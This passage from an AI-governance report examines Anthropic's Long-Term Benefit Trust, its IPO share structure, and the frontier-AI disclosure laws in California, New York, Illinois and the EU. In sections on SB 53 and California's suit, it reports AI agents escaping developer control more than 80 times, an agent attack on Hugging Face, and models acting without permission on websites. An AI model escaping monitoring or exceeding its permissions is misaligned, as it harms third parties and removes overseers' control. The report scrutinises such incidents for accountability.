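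Stein-Perlman asked Anthropic to publish the trust agreement, to promise to announce any change to the trust's powers, and to say whether the trustees had chosen the director they were due to elect in the autumn of 2023. Anthropic answered the last question in May, announcing that the trustees had elected Jay Kreps, chief executive of the data company Confluent. Israel told TIME that the trust would elect two of the five directors from July and three from November.

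Israel also conceded that he knew of no way for the public to sue Anthropic if it put profit ahead of safety, a limit that advocates of the structure seldom discuss. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic can put safety ahead of profit with less fear that its shareholders will sue, but he said the legal form gives the board "a flexibility, not a mandate". Enforcing the mission therefore depends mostly on the trust, since replacing directors is the only sanction anyone can use to protect it.

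### The certificate from Delaware

Anthropic had not published the percentages, but some of them were in its certificate of incorporation, a document that every Delaware company must file with the state and that anyone can order. Stein-Perlman ordered a copy in June 2024 and reported the results in *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*. The certificate lets stockholders meet the threshold for changing the trust's rights in either of two ways, both of which became harder a year after the trust gained its full powers in November 2024. In the table, preferred stock means the shares that investors bought in private funding rounds, the first of which was Series A.

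| Route | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate votes by group | A majority of the founders' voting shares, of the Series A stock and of the other voting preferred stock | 75% of the founders' voting shares, 50% of the Series A stock and 75% of the other voting preferred stock |
| One vote of all voting shares | 75% | 85% |

The count excludes non-voting preferred stock and the trust's own shares. Changing these parts of the certificate also requires approval from at least 75% of the directors, or four on a board of five. Once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of those three would have had to agree to any change that weakened the trust.

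This was much better protection than Stein-Perlman had feared, but it covered only the certificate. Stockholders might still be able to gain power over the trustees by amending the trust agreement, which was a separate document. Morley and colleagues had written that all the documents used a single set of amendment procedures, which suggests the same thresholds applied to both, but readers had only the lawyers' statement to rely on.

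Stein-Perlman left most of his original questions open but softened two of them in later comments. Someone independent told him that letting the company and its stockholders enforce a purpose trust is normal in Delaware and matters only if the trustees break the rules, though he had not verified this. He gave up on working out exactly who held which shares, but tentatively called the thresholds "super reasonable". He still wanted Anthropic to publish the agreement, or to let an outsider he trusted read it under a confidentiality agreement and report any serious concerns. The second option would have placed very little burden on Anthropic.

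When someone asked in February 2026 whether Anthropic had quietly edited its mission as OpenAI had, the programmer Willison (2026) compared the certificates Stein-Perlman had shared online. The 2021 version committed the company to AI "for the cultural, social and technological improvement of humanity", while later versions refer to humanity's long-term benefit. Willison found the changes much less interesting than OpenAI's.

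Meanwhile, the trust was earning Anthropic credit on SaferAI's scorecard, although outsiders could not read its rules. Meta had published the deed of the trust behind its Oversight Board years before, so Anthropic had a precedent for publishing the rules.

### Empty seats

The trustees' names were public from the start, so outsiders noticed that the seats were often empty. Matheny left in December 2023, and Christiano left the following April to join the US government's AI Safety Institute. In June 2024 Stein-Perlman pointed out that the trust had replaced neither of them. It had also not yet filled a board seat that a departing director had left.

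Anthropic later announced that Richard Fontaine, head of the think tank Center for a New American Security, had joined, and explained that the existing trustees choose new ones "in consultation with" the company. In January 2026, Anthropic (2026) announced that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, was joining and that Bahl and Robinson were leaving. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, joined in July. In August, Cuéllar gave up his seat to become Anthropic's first chief global affairs officer. Kahn (2026) reported in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* that Stubbs had joined on 21 October. One seat was still vacant, and only Shah remained of the five founding trustees.

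Cuéllar's move deserves more attention than it got, because the prospect of a well-paid job at the company he oversees could matter as much to a trustee as equity would. Nothing public suggests that Cuéllar was lenient with Anthropic in his seven months as a trustee. But the company's usual phrase, "financially disinterested", covers only what trustees own while they serve.

The board had a vacancy as well. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, a post on the forum LessWrong, loops (2026) pieced together who held each seat from the certificate and Anthropic's announcements on 7 October. The board had grown to seven seats. Common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei, the chief executive and the president, and preferred shareholders had elected the investor Yasmin Razavi. The trust had the other four seats, but Kreps had resigned in May and the trustees had not replaced him. The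 trust's remaining directors were Reed Hastings, co-founder of Netflix; Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis; and Chris Liddell, a former official in the Trump White House.

Five months after Kreps left, the trust had chosen half of the sitting directors, although it could elect a majority. If the board had split three against three, Dario Amodei would have decided the matter, because the certificate gives the chief executive the casting vote unless he has a conflict of interest. A vote on his own dismissal would presumably count as a conflict. The trustees could have given their appointees a majority at any time by filling the vacant seat.

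The post also narrowed the old question about amendments. loops found no provision in the latest certificate that would let other shareholders override the trust. For example, converting the Class T stock into ordinary shares required the trustees' consent. Stein-Perlman had noticed a similar clause in 2024 but thought he must be misreading it. If loops is right, any power to dismantle the trust against the trustees' will could only be in the trust agreement. On 22 October, a Wall Street Journal report republished by Bilanz as *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026) still called the trust opaque and its terms undisclosed.

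### What the sale of shares made public

A company that wants to sell shares to the American public must file a registration statement, Form S-1, with the Securities and Exchange Commission. Most of it is the prospectus, which describes the business, its risks and who controls it. The company must attach its charter and important contracts as exhibits. Investors can sue over a material falsehood or omission, so the company's lawyers have a strong reason to disclose unfavorable facts.

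Securities rules let a company submit a draft filing privately for the Commission's staff to review, and Anthropic announced on 1 June 2026 that it had done so. For the next few months the public depended on leaks. In September Reuters obtained a copy of the draft and described the founders' plan to keep control, in a story The Straits Times ran as *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via 'Founder LLC'*. Anthropic filed publicly on 26 October and went public on 19 November, so investors had just over three weeks to study a document of more than 330 pages and its 33 exhibits.

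Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes five classes of common stock. Ordinary companies have one or two.

| Class | Who holds it | What it votes on | Economic rights |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, among others | One vote per share on general matters | Yes |
| N | Mostly strategic business partners | Nothing, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Electing and removing a majority of directors | None |
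| F | Founder LLC, a company formed by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of all votes on general matters, including the election of the other directors | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters | None |

The Class F stock is a single share. Each continuing founder gets one vote on how to use it, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*, so any four of the seven can decide the outcome of a general shareholder vote. Because the trust picks a majority of the directors and the founders can decide the rest, public shareholders cannot elect any director against the founders' wishes. UA.News' *Anthropic founders to hold 50.1% of voting rights*, citing CNBC, reports that the founders' voting power does not shrink if they sell their shares or if Anthropic issues new ones. Anthropic warned investors that the trust, Founder LLC and individual founders might have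 interests that differ from theirs.

NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* confirms that, as in 2023, the trustees cannot remove CEO Dario Amodei directly. They can replace the directors they elected with others willing to remove him. That would be slow and very public, and the trustees would have to find up to four people prepared to join the board for that purpose.

The trust's power also exempts Anthropic from some rules on board independence, which few people would have guessed from the 2023 announcement. Nasdaq treats a business as a "controlled company" when one holder can elect most of its directors, and excuses it from requirements such as an independent nominating and governance committee. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust, and has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on that committee, according to *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), a Reuters report published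 by The Standard. The exemption makes sense for a family firm, where outside directors would only get in the owner's way, but it fits Anthropic badly because a trust that is supposed to be independent of executives has enabled one to join the committee.

The same report names the two members of the board's safety and risk committee, Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust fills both of their seats, so the trustees could in principle change the committee by replacing them. Neither has a background in AI research. The report does not state whether the committee can stop a release, as OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can.

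Once most of the founders have left and the Class F share is gone, Anthropic's board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Shareholders would then elect only some of the directors each year, which slows a hostile takeover. Large American companies have mostly abandoned this arrangement because it also protects directors from ordinary investors. Anthropic also wrote provisions for the loss of the Class T stock. Even if it passed to someone with no commitment to the mission, directors would still have to follow the charter's public-benefit provisions.

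### The exhibits

*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) lists the trust agreement as Exhibit 99.1 and the founders' agreement as Exhibit 99.2. Under the Commission's rules, the number 99 is for additional documents that a company wishes to file, while charters, contracts that define shareholders' rights and material business contracts have their own numbers. The difference could matter later because a listed company has to report a charter amendment within days but may not have to report a change to an additional exhibit so promptly. Stein-Perlman's request that Anthropic commit to announcing changes to the trust is therefore still worth making.

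Other exhibits contain governance facts that Anthropic had never publicized. Two charities that own shares have given Dario Amodei an irrevocable right to vote them. Employees lose their Class E stock, and the small say in the company that comes with it, if they go to work for a competitor. Amazon has agreed to cap its stake at 12%. Google can make $30 billion of its funding depend on revenue targets, which is the kind of commercial pressure the trust exists to withstand.

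The public can't see how strong that pressure is, because Anthropic redacted the targets. Companies may redact contract terms that they treat as confidential and that aren't material to investors. A revenue target might help a safety campaigner understand why a company hurried a release, but materiality depends on what matters to someone buying shares.

Anthropic also writes differently for different audiences. In 2023 it told the public that public benefit and commercial success were "often strongly synergistic". In 2026 it made a similar point to investors, but had to add that its structure could lead to decisions that conflict with their short-, medium- or long-term financial interests, and that it might delay or abandon opportunities. The statement to investors is more useful for judging whether the mission could hurt Anthropic's business.

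### The 2024 questions, two years on

One of Stein-Perlman's four original questions was what it meant for the company and some of its stockholders to enforce the trust. He had more or less dropped this concern by the time of the filing. The agreement is now available and can settle the question, including how large a stake a group of stockholders needs and how long they must hold it.

His second question, about the vote needed to change the trust without the trustees, is the most important and has become more complicated. The percentages he found in 2024 relied on separate votes by holders of preferred stock. Anthropic's prospectus divides the company's stock into five classes of common shares, so the old formula presumably had to change for the listing. If the threshold were still 85% of all votes and the founders' new Class F share counted towards it, the founders could block any amendment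 with their 50.1%, but they would need about 70% of everyone else's votes to pass one. With a 75% threshold, they would need about half. If Class F did not count, outside investors might be able to reach the threshold without the founders. The first things to look for in the trust agreement and the charter are therefore the percentage and whose votes count. Reuters' report on Anthropic's governance covered the founders' succession in some detail but gave neither.

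The filing largely allays the fear that Amazon and Google might gather the votes to overturn the trust. Strategic business partners mostly hold Class N stock, which has no general vote. If they sell it to an unrelated buyer, it becomes voting stock, but the buyer gets the votes.

The third question was whether the unpublished agreement hid some other problem. Lawyers can now check, but they still can't see every document. Another document loops had asked for was the Voting Agreement, a contract that the trust seems to have been party to and that might have restricted its choice of directors. Rijo's list of exhibits includes an investors' rights agreement and a stockholders' agreement but nothing by that name. Private companies' voting agreements usually end when the shares are listed, so this one may no longer matter, but it might still explain how the trustees chose directors between 2024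 and 2026.

Stein-Perlman's last question was why the trustees took until May 2024 to elect Kreps, and how they picked him. A prospectus is unlikely to answer that, because it describes a company's current directors and Kreps had already left. Anthropic has disclosed who sits on the trust and, with the exhibits, what the trustees may do. It has still disclosed very little at the fourth level, which covers what the trustees decided and why. Anthropic's *2026 Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year, ends with a commentary by the trustees. That commentary is the natural place for them to explain a vacancy, an appointment or a disagreement with management.

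Experts who read the prospectus worried more about the mission than about the trust. According to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit*, they said Anthropic had left itself wide leeway to decide how to measure its benefit to society. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell's Tech Policy Institute, said the test would come when the public benefit became costly. Stavros Gadinis, a law professor at Berkeley, said the legal form has some use. Twitter's directors had to accept Elon Musk's very high offer in their shareholders' interest, whatever they thought of him, whereas directors of a public benefit corporation can weigh other factors before they sell.

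Critics had been asking for the trust agreement for more than two years when Anthropic filed it, but there is little sign that they hastened the filing. When loops repeated the request 19 days beforehand, Anthropic had been working on its registration statement for months and probably knew what it would attach. Stein-Perlman's work on the certificate did, however, show readers which clause to look for in Exhibit 99.1.

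### SpaceX and xAI

Musk's AI company, xAI, reached the stock market a few months earlier as part of SpaceX, his rocket company. ArcaMax reported in early June 2026 that SpaceX was a week from listing. Reuters wrote in its September story that SpaceX's offering had concentrated power with Musk, whereas Anthropic's plan would spread it among seven founders. SpaceX had no obvious counterpart to Anthropic's trust.

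Securities law is good at revealing who controls the company that sells the shares. It is less helpful for a laboratory inside a much larger business, such as xAI within SpaceX, where investors also care about rockets and satellites. Knowing that Musk controls SpaceX does not reveal who at xAI reviews a model before its release, or whether that person can block it.

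## Laws that require companies to publish how they govern risk

Since 1 January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish how they govern severe risks, whether they are private, listed or part of a larger company. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws that take effect in 2027. The European Union's rules give regulators far more information than they give the public.

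### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, in September 2025. It covers companies that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to those that also have annual revenue above $500 million, including their affiliates' revenue.

California's *SB 53* requires a large developer to write a "frontier AI framework", follow it and post it on its website. The framework must cover ten subjects. Most are technical, such as how the company tests for dangerous abilities and protects unreleased models from theft, but two concern governance. The company must describe how it reviews test results when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house, and how it goes about "instituting internal governance practices to ensure implementation of these processes".

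These clauses give companies a lot of discretion over how much to disclose. If Tarn, the invented company, wrote that its Safety Council reviews the test results before every release and reports to the chief executive, that would probably satisfy both. Tarn would not have to name the Council's members, publish its charter, disclose its votes or explain what happens when the chief executive disagrees with it.

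SB 53 is stricter about what happens after publication. Tarn must comply with its own framework and may not make materially false or misleading statements about whether it does. If it makes a material change to the framework, it must publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. Google DeepMind removed the names of its three oversight bodies from its framework a few months before this rule took effect. A company that made a material change like that today would have to publish its reasons.

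Large developers must also publish a report with each new model. It summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, how much outside evaluators were involved, and what else the company did to follow its framework. The report doesn't have to identify who approved the release or mention any objections.

Other information goes only to the state. ZwillGen (2025), a law firm, notes that large developers must send California's Office of Emergency Services their assessments of catastrophic risk from models they use in-house, normally every three months. Developers must also report a "critical safety incident" to the office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The public can't obtain the assessments or incident reports through a records request. From 2027 the office will publish an anonymised summary of the incidents each year.

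Companies may redact the documents they publish where necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. It would be hard to justify removing the name of a committee on any of the permitted grounds for redaction, but companies can usually leave out details that the law doesn't require.

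The whistleblower clause protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a serious danger to the attorney general, a federal authority or someone inside the company who has the power to address it. Large developers must offer an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to anyone who uses it and pass the reports to directors every quarter. The clause does not cover disclosures to outside evaluators such as METR, so it would have been little help to the three researchers OpenAI dismissed.

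Only the attorney general can seek penalties for breaches of the publication rules, up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company that counts as large.

### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December after lawmakers agreed to change it. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026) explains that the changes replaced much of the act's text with language from California's law. Hochul signed the amended version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

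Large developers in New York will therefore have much the same duty to publish and follow a framework. They will have only 72 hours to report a safety incident. They must also file a statement with the state that identifies the company and its significant owners, a small governance disclosure that California does not require. The Act has no whistleblower clause, but New York's general labour law protects workers who report a substantial danger to public safety. Hochul announced penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones when she signed the bill.

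New York could eventually obtain more disclosure than California because its Department of Financial Services will run the law. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the Department's broad power to write and enforce rules. The Department already supervises banks and insurers, so it is used to asking who in a company is responsible for a risk.

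Illinois followed in July 2026 with its Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this requirement a significant step beyond the other two states. Disclosure and whistleblower duties begin in January 2027, and the framework and audit duties begin in January 2028 (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Staff will also get confidential channels for raising concerns.

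*Show Your Work* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, explains that the auditors will check whether a company follows its own framework. Precise wording therefore matters more. If Tarn's framework requires a majority of the Safety Council to approve each release, an auditor can ask for the minutes and count the votes. Almost any procedure would satisfy a framework that only requires review by "appropriate" people. Companies may respond to audits by making their frameworks vaguer, unless regulators or customers insist on detail.

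When the Illinois governor signed the law, Dougherty (2026) reported that lawmakers estimate the three states make up about 40% of the American AI market. A developer is unlikely to write a different framework for each state, so the strictest requirements will probably shape the one it publishes.

### The European Union

The EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models and adds duties for those that pose "systemic risk". It presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold, poses such a risk. Developers of these models must assess and reduce severe risks, report serious incidents and secure their systems. They must also publish a summary of their training data. The Act itself does not require them to publish anything about their committees.

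The governance duties come from a Code of Practice that the European Commission published in July 2025. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by signing the code or by other means. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI accepted only the chapter on safety and security.

That chapter demands more than SB 53 about internal structure. A signatory's safety framework, which goes to the Commission's AI Office, must say who oversees systemic risk at board level, who manages it day to day, who monitors the managers, and who provides assurance, for example through internal audit. The company must publish a summary only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk, and it may leave out sensitive commercial information.

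Little of this may reach outsiders. As a signatory, Mistral, for example, should have given the AI Office a framework, but it had still not published one by July 2026. Its customers don't know who can stop a release there, though officials may.

The EU's whistleblower directive has covered breaches of the AI Act since August 2026. The Code encourages companies to remind staff of their whistleblowing policies every year and suggests a website as one place to keep the policies. In August 2026, the Commission also gained the power to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with revenue of $50 billion, the maximum fine would be about $1.5 billion, compared with $1 million per violation in California.

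| Law | Who has the main duties | What the public gets | What goes to a regulator | Protection for staff | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ operations and $500 million revenue | Framework; report on each new model | Incidents; risks from in-house use | Safety staff, with an anonymous channel | January 2026 |
| New York, RAISE Act | Much the same companies | Much the same documents | Incidents; statement of ownership | General labour law | January 2027 |
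| Illinois | Large frontier developers | Framework, with an annual audit | Safety incidents | Confidential channels | January 2027; framework and audit 2028 |
| EU AI Act and Code | Developers of models with systemic risk | Summaries, where necessary | Full framework; model reports; serious incidents | EU whistleblower directive | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

### What the frameworks tell a reader

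Most of the large developers already had safety frameworks when SB 53 took effect. OpenAI relied on its April 2025 Preparedness Framework. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for the law in December 2025 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document. Google DeepMind had version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework. The table shows how much the three companies disclosed about release decisions in the policies they had on the day the law took effect, using the Responsible Scaling Policy for Anthropic.

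| Level of disclosure | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| That a body exists | Safety Advisory Group; the board's safety committee | Responsible Scaling Officer; the board; the Long-Term Benefit Trust | An "appropriate governance function" |
| Who sits on it | Roles only; the committee's members are public elsewhere | Role only; the officer's name is public elsewhere | Not stated |
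| What it may do | The group recommends, the chief executive decides, the board can reverse the decision | The chief executive and the officer decide, then inform the board and the trust | Must approve the safety case before a release |
| What it decided and why | Promises reasons for major releases | Promises summaries of its assessments | No account of the body's decisions |

A reader could work out who was able to stop a release at OpenAI (the chief executive or the board) and at Anthropic (presumably either the chief executive or the Responsible Scaling Officer, because both had to agree). Google DeepMind's framework required someone to approve a release but did not specify who. The Future of Life Institute also criticized this omission in July 2026, so the gap remained six months after SB 53 took effect.

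OpenAI and Anthropic had published these facts before any law required them to. SB 53 made it riskier for them to ignore what they had written, but it does not seem to have led Google DeepMind to be as specific. The law's wording may be the reason, since a company can truthfully describe a governance practice without identifying the people who carry it out.

Anthropic's use of two documents also makes it unclear which changes the company must justify. In February 2026 it replaced its voluntary Responsible Scaling Policy. If only the compliance framework counts under SB 53, Anthropic could have weakened the voluntary policy without having to justify the change. Anthropic has generally explained its revisions to that policy, but a less open company could put the minimum in its legal document and keep its more ambitious promises in a voluntary one, where it could drop them without giving a reason.

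California has not yet decided how much detail it wants in companies' frameworks. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report led by Scott Singer, treats this as one of the main choices the state faces in carrying out SB 53. The report supports the law's approach, in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. It also argues that California needs a stronger system of outside assessment. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a contributor, finished his work on the report before he joined Anthropic's staff.

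### The first complaint under SB 53

In February 2026, the Midas Project, one of the groups behind the *OpenAI Files*, made the first prominent accusation under SB 53, alleging that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model as highly capable at hacking. Its framework called for safeguards against such a model acting against its developer's intentions, and the group argued that OpenAI had released the model without them. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reported that the company rejected the accusation, saying that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards to apply only when a model could also work on its own for long periods.

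Before 2026, a company that broke its own framework risked only criticism. Under SB 53, a campaign group could cite OpenAI's published framework and allege a violation of the law. But the group could not sue, and nothing public indicates that Attorney General Rob Bonta's office acted on its complaint. The framework also did not make clear who had decided, before the release, that the narrower reading was correct.

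### California's suit against OpenAI

The attack on Hugging Face came five months later. In *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, Pho (2026) reported that the state said the attack did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting a critical safety incident. In most cases, that threshold requires death, bodily injury or a catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously hurt or over $1 billion in damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring also counts, but only if the behaviour shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

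OpenAI opposed SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026 it asked California to strengthen the law (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, said Governor Newsom should have accepted his earlier, broader bill, SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

Meanwhile, officials used their general powers to seek information. That August, fifteen states jointly demanded transparency from OpenAI (Pennsylvania Attorney General's office, *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*). California Attorney General Bonta opened a formal investigation and, around the start of October, served OpenAI with a subpoena, a legal demand for evidence. His office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) described the subpoena as part of a wider inquiry into security incidents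 involving the company's models.

On 16 November Bonta sued OpenAI. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the complaint makes two claims. The first is under the Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The second is that OpenAI's development and testing are a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. Neither claim is under SB 53. The state is seeking $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, a court order changing OpenAI's practices, and any profits from the alleged misconduct.

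Bonta accuses OpenAI of deception, not of failing to publish a document that the law required. According to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026), the state alleges "misleading statements to consumers and the public" and poor safety procedures. OpenAI had assured the public that it tested its models under strict controls and constant oversight, but the state says it ignored or missed signs that agents were escaping. If a court agrees, a company's public description of its oversight could expose it to liability even where no disclosure law applies. That would make statements about governance more reliable, though lawyers might also advise companies to make fewer of them.

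California also says in its complaint that the true extent of the violations is unknown because of OpenAI's "lack of transparency and misrepresentations", as quoted in Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). Bonta's office told reporters that OpenAI had not answered its detailed questions, according to Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). SB 53 barely deals with companies' answers to investigators.

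OpenAI did tell the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and the figure appears in the complaint. Bonta called the Hugging Face attack "only one of 80 known incidents", but OpenAI counted the incidents itself, and most were not attacks on another company.

OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the suit appeared to single the company out over a problem that every major laboratory had found. He pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since July, and to its stronger safeguards. The defence has some merit, since Anthropic reported in October that its models had also acted without permission on real websites. But it does not address the charge that OpenAI's earlier statements about its controls were misleading, on which no court has yet ruled.

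Bonta sued both the operating company and the OpenAI Foundation, which houses the Safety and Security Committee. Lawyers may therefore be able to ask what the committee knew about the earlier escapes, which campaigners had failed to find out. Any answers would come from a lawsuit under older laws, not from the framework that SB 53 requires OpenAI to publish.

### State laws or a federal one

AI companies and their allies in Washington have tried several times to replace state AI laws with a single federal standard, or to remove them without a replacement. Congress can override state law, which is called pre-emption. In July 2025 Congress rejected a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Anthropic had lobbied members of Congress against the bill containing the ban (Albergotti, 2025, *Anthropic emerges as an adversary to Trump's big bill*).

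That November, 36 attorneys general opposed another attempt, this time in a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's office. On 11 December, President Trump issued an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that they considered too burdensome. The order referred to "50 discordant State ones", as quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and the laws that Newsom and Hochul signed remained in place.

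Companies have a reasonable case for one standard, because different deadlines, auditors and regulators in three states can cost them money without giving the public any new information. But the other two states modeled their laws on California's, so the laws differ less than one might expect. It is harder to say how much a federal law would require of companies in return for removing the state laws.

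In October 2026 Politico obtained a draft federal bill that Anthropic was circulating among members of Congress. The bill would require developers to establish safety frameworks, publish reports on new models and protect whistleblowers. Independent evaluators registered with the Commerce Department would assess the companies regularly. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* relays Politico's account that the bill would also override state and local rules on public risk disclosures, outside audits and critical incident reporting. California, New York and Illinois rely mostly on these kinds of rules to get information from developers.

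The draft would let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of causing more than $1 billion in damage or of killing or severely injuring more than 50 people. The danger would have to come from a cyberattack, a biological weapon or a model escaping its developer's control. The Commerce Department would also need a judge's order. The attack on Hugging Face would presumably have fallen below the damage and casualty thresholds too.

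The timing upset Anthropic's usual supporters. In June the company had written that "absent a strong federal law, states should retain full authority to legislate", according to AFP's *Anthropic proposes law regulating AI to US lawmakers*. In *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, thezvi accused Anthropic of trading away important state laws for some transparency and little enforcement, though he admitted he had not yet read the full text. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan called the bill "astonishingly bad".

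Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI was less critical. He thought the bill was "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading laboratories had offered. He considered its rule-making and emergency shutdown powers weaker than those in the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House bill from the summer, but thought it improved on that bill in some respects, including auditors' access to information. He suggested there could be a good-faith reason to limit federal power, since a hostile president could use emergency authority against a company he disliked. Anthropic had cause to worry about that, because the government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June.

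Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the company had written the draft to turn its published proposals into legislative language for a few congressional offices. thezvi quotes the reply in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. Cimino said that pre-emption should be narrow, "even scalpel-like", and that Congress should override state safety laws only with a very strong federal standard. He argued that common national rules made sense for disclosing tests and reporting incidents, but said states would keep their whistleblower laws, child protection laws and common-law liability. He said Anthropic would revise the text to make clear that states could still set standards for independent evaluators and regulate a company's ability to shut down a model.

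The critics' objection still stands, because Cimino conceded other points but defended pre-empting disclosure rules. A federal framework might be as informative as California's, or more so if evaluators published their findings. But a state could no longer respond to a vague framework by demanding a clearer one. If federal law did not require companies to identify who can stop a release, New York's financial regulator probably could not require it either.

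A court could also weaken these laws without Congress. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, is challenging a different California law, which requires companies to publish summaries of their training data. It argues that the law violates the constitutional right to free speech because the government may not compel a company to speak without a good enough reason. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear an appeals court ruling could apply much more broadly. A requirement to describe internal governance might be easier to defend than the training data law because it reveals fewer trade secrets, but it still compels speech.

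### Whether outside pressure produced the duties

Campaigners had a direct part in SB 53. The California Legislature's official analysis lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as the bill's source. The bill followed the failure of SB 1047 and the work of an expert group that Newsom convened, so the campaigners did not write the policy alone.

*California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that lawmakers weakened SB 53 after lobbying by technology companies, giving up provisions on safety and liability. Anthropic endorsed the bill before it passed, which committed the company to little new because SB 53 mostly required what it already published. Hochul's changes then brought New York's law close to the same standard. Fisher Phillips calls the amended law narrower and less punitive than the version the legislature had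 passed.

The influence of the press is harder to trace. The 2024 reports on OpenAI's exit agreements made it easier to argue for whistleblower protection. But the public arguments about naming overseers, which began with DeepMind's ethics board, had almost no effect on these laws. None of the American laws requires a company to publish the names of its safety committee members.

Some of SB 53's duties went beyond what companies had volunteered. Before the law, several companies had no anonymous channel that staff could legally rely on, and none was legally required to explain changes to its framework. But SB 53 does not require companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, and most were still withholding them in July 2026. OpenAI's count of more than 80 escapes from control was the most revealing fact of the law's first year, and it became public through an investigation under California's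 general powers rather than SB 53.

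## Whether published commitments held, and the demand for access inside companies

Before SB 53, a company that broke its own safety framework risked little more than embarrassment, so how well companies kept their earlier promises is a fair test of whether publishing a commitment is enough to make them honor it.

### Promises to governments

In July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, made eight voluntary commitments to the Biden White House, on subjects such as safety testing, security and labels for AI-generated content. Eight more signed that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence on each of the 16 companies. The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83% and Apple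 last with 13%, although it had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence.

The scores measure public evidence of compliance rather than compliance itself. The researchers used only what companies had released themselves, and gave a zero on any indicator for which they found nothing. Yet only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything. A company that guarded its models well but kept quiet about it would have scored the same as one that did nothing. This probably explains part of the 17% average for protecting model weights, since security teams have good reasons to say little.

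Nobody had arranged to check on the companies either. Wang and colleagues suggest that signatories to any future agreement publish a report after six months on what they did to meet each commitment. They also want companies to disclose what they changed because of the commitment, since a company can easily keep a promise to do what it was already doing.

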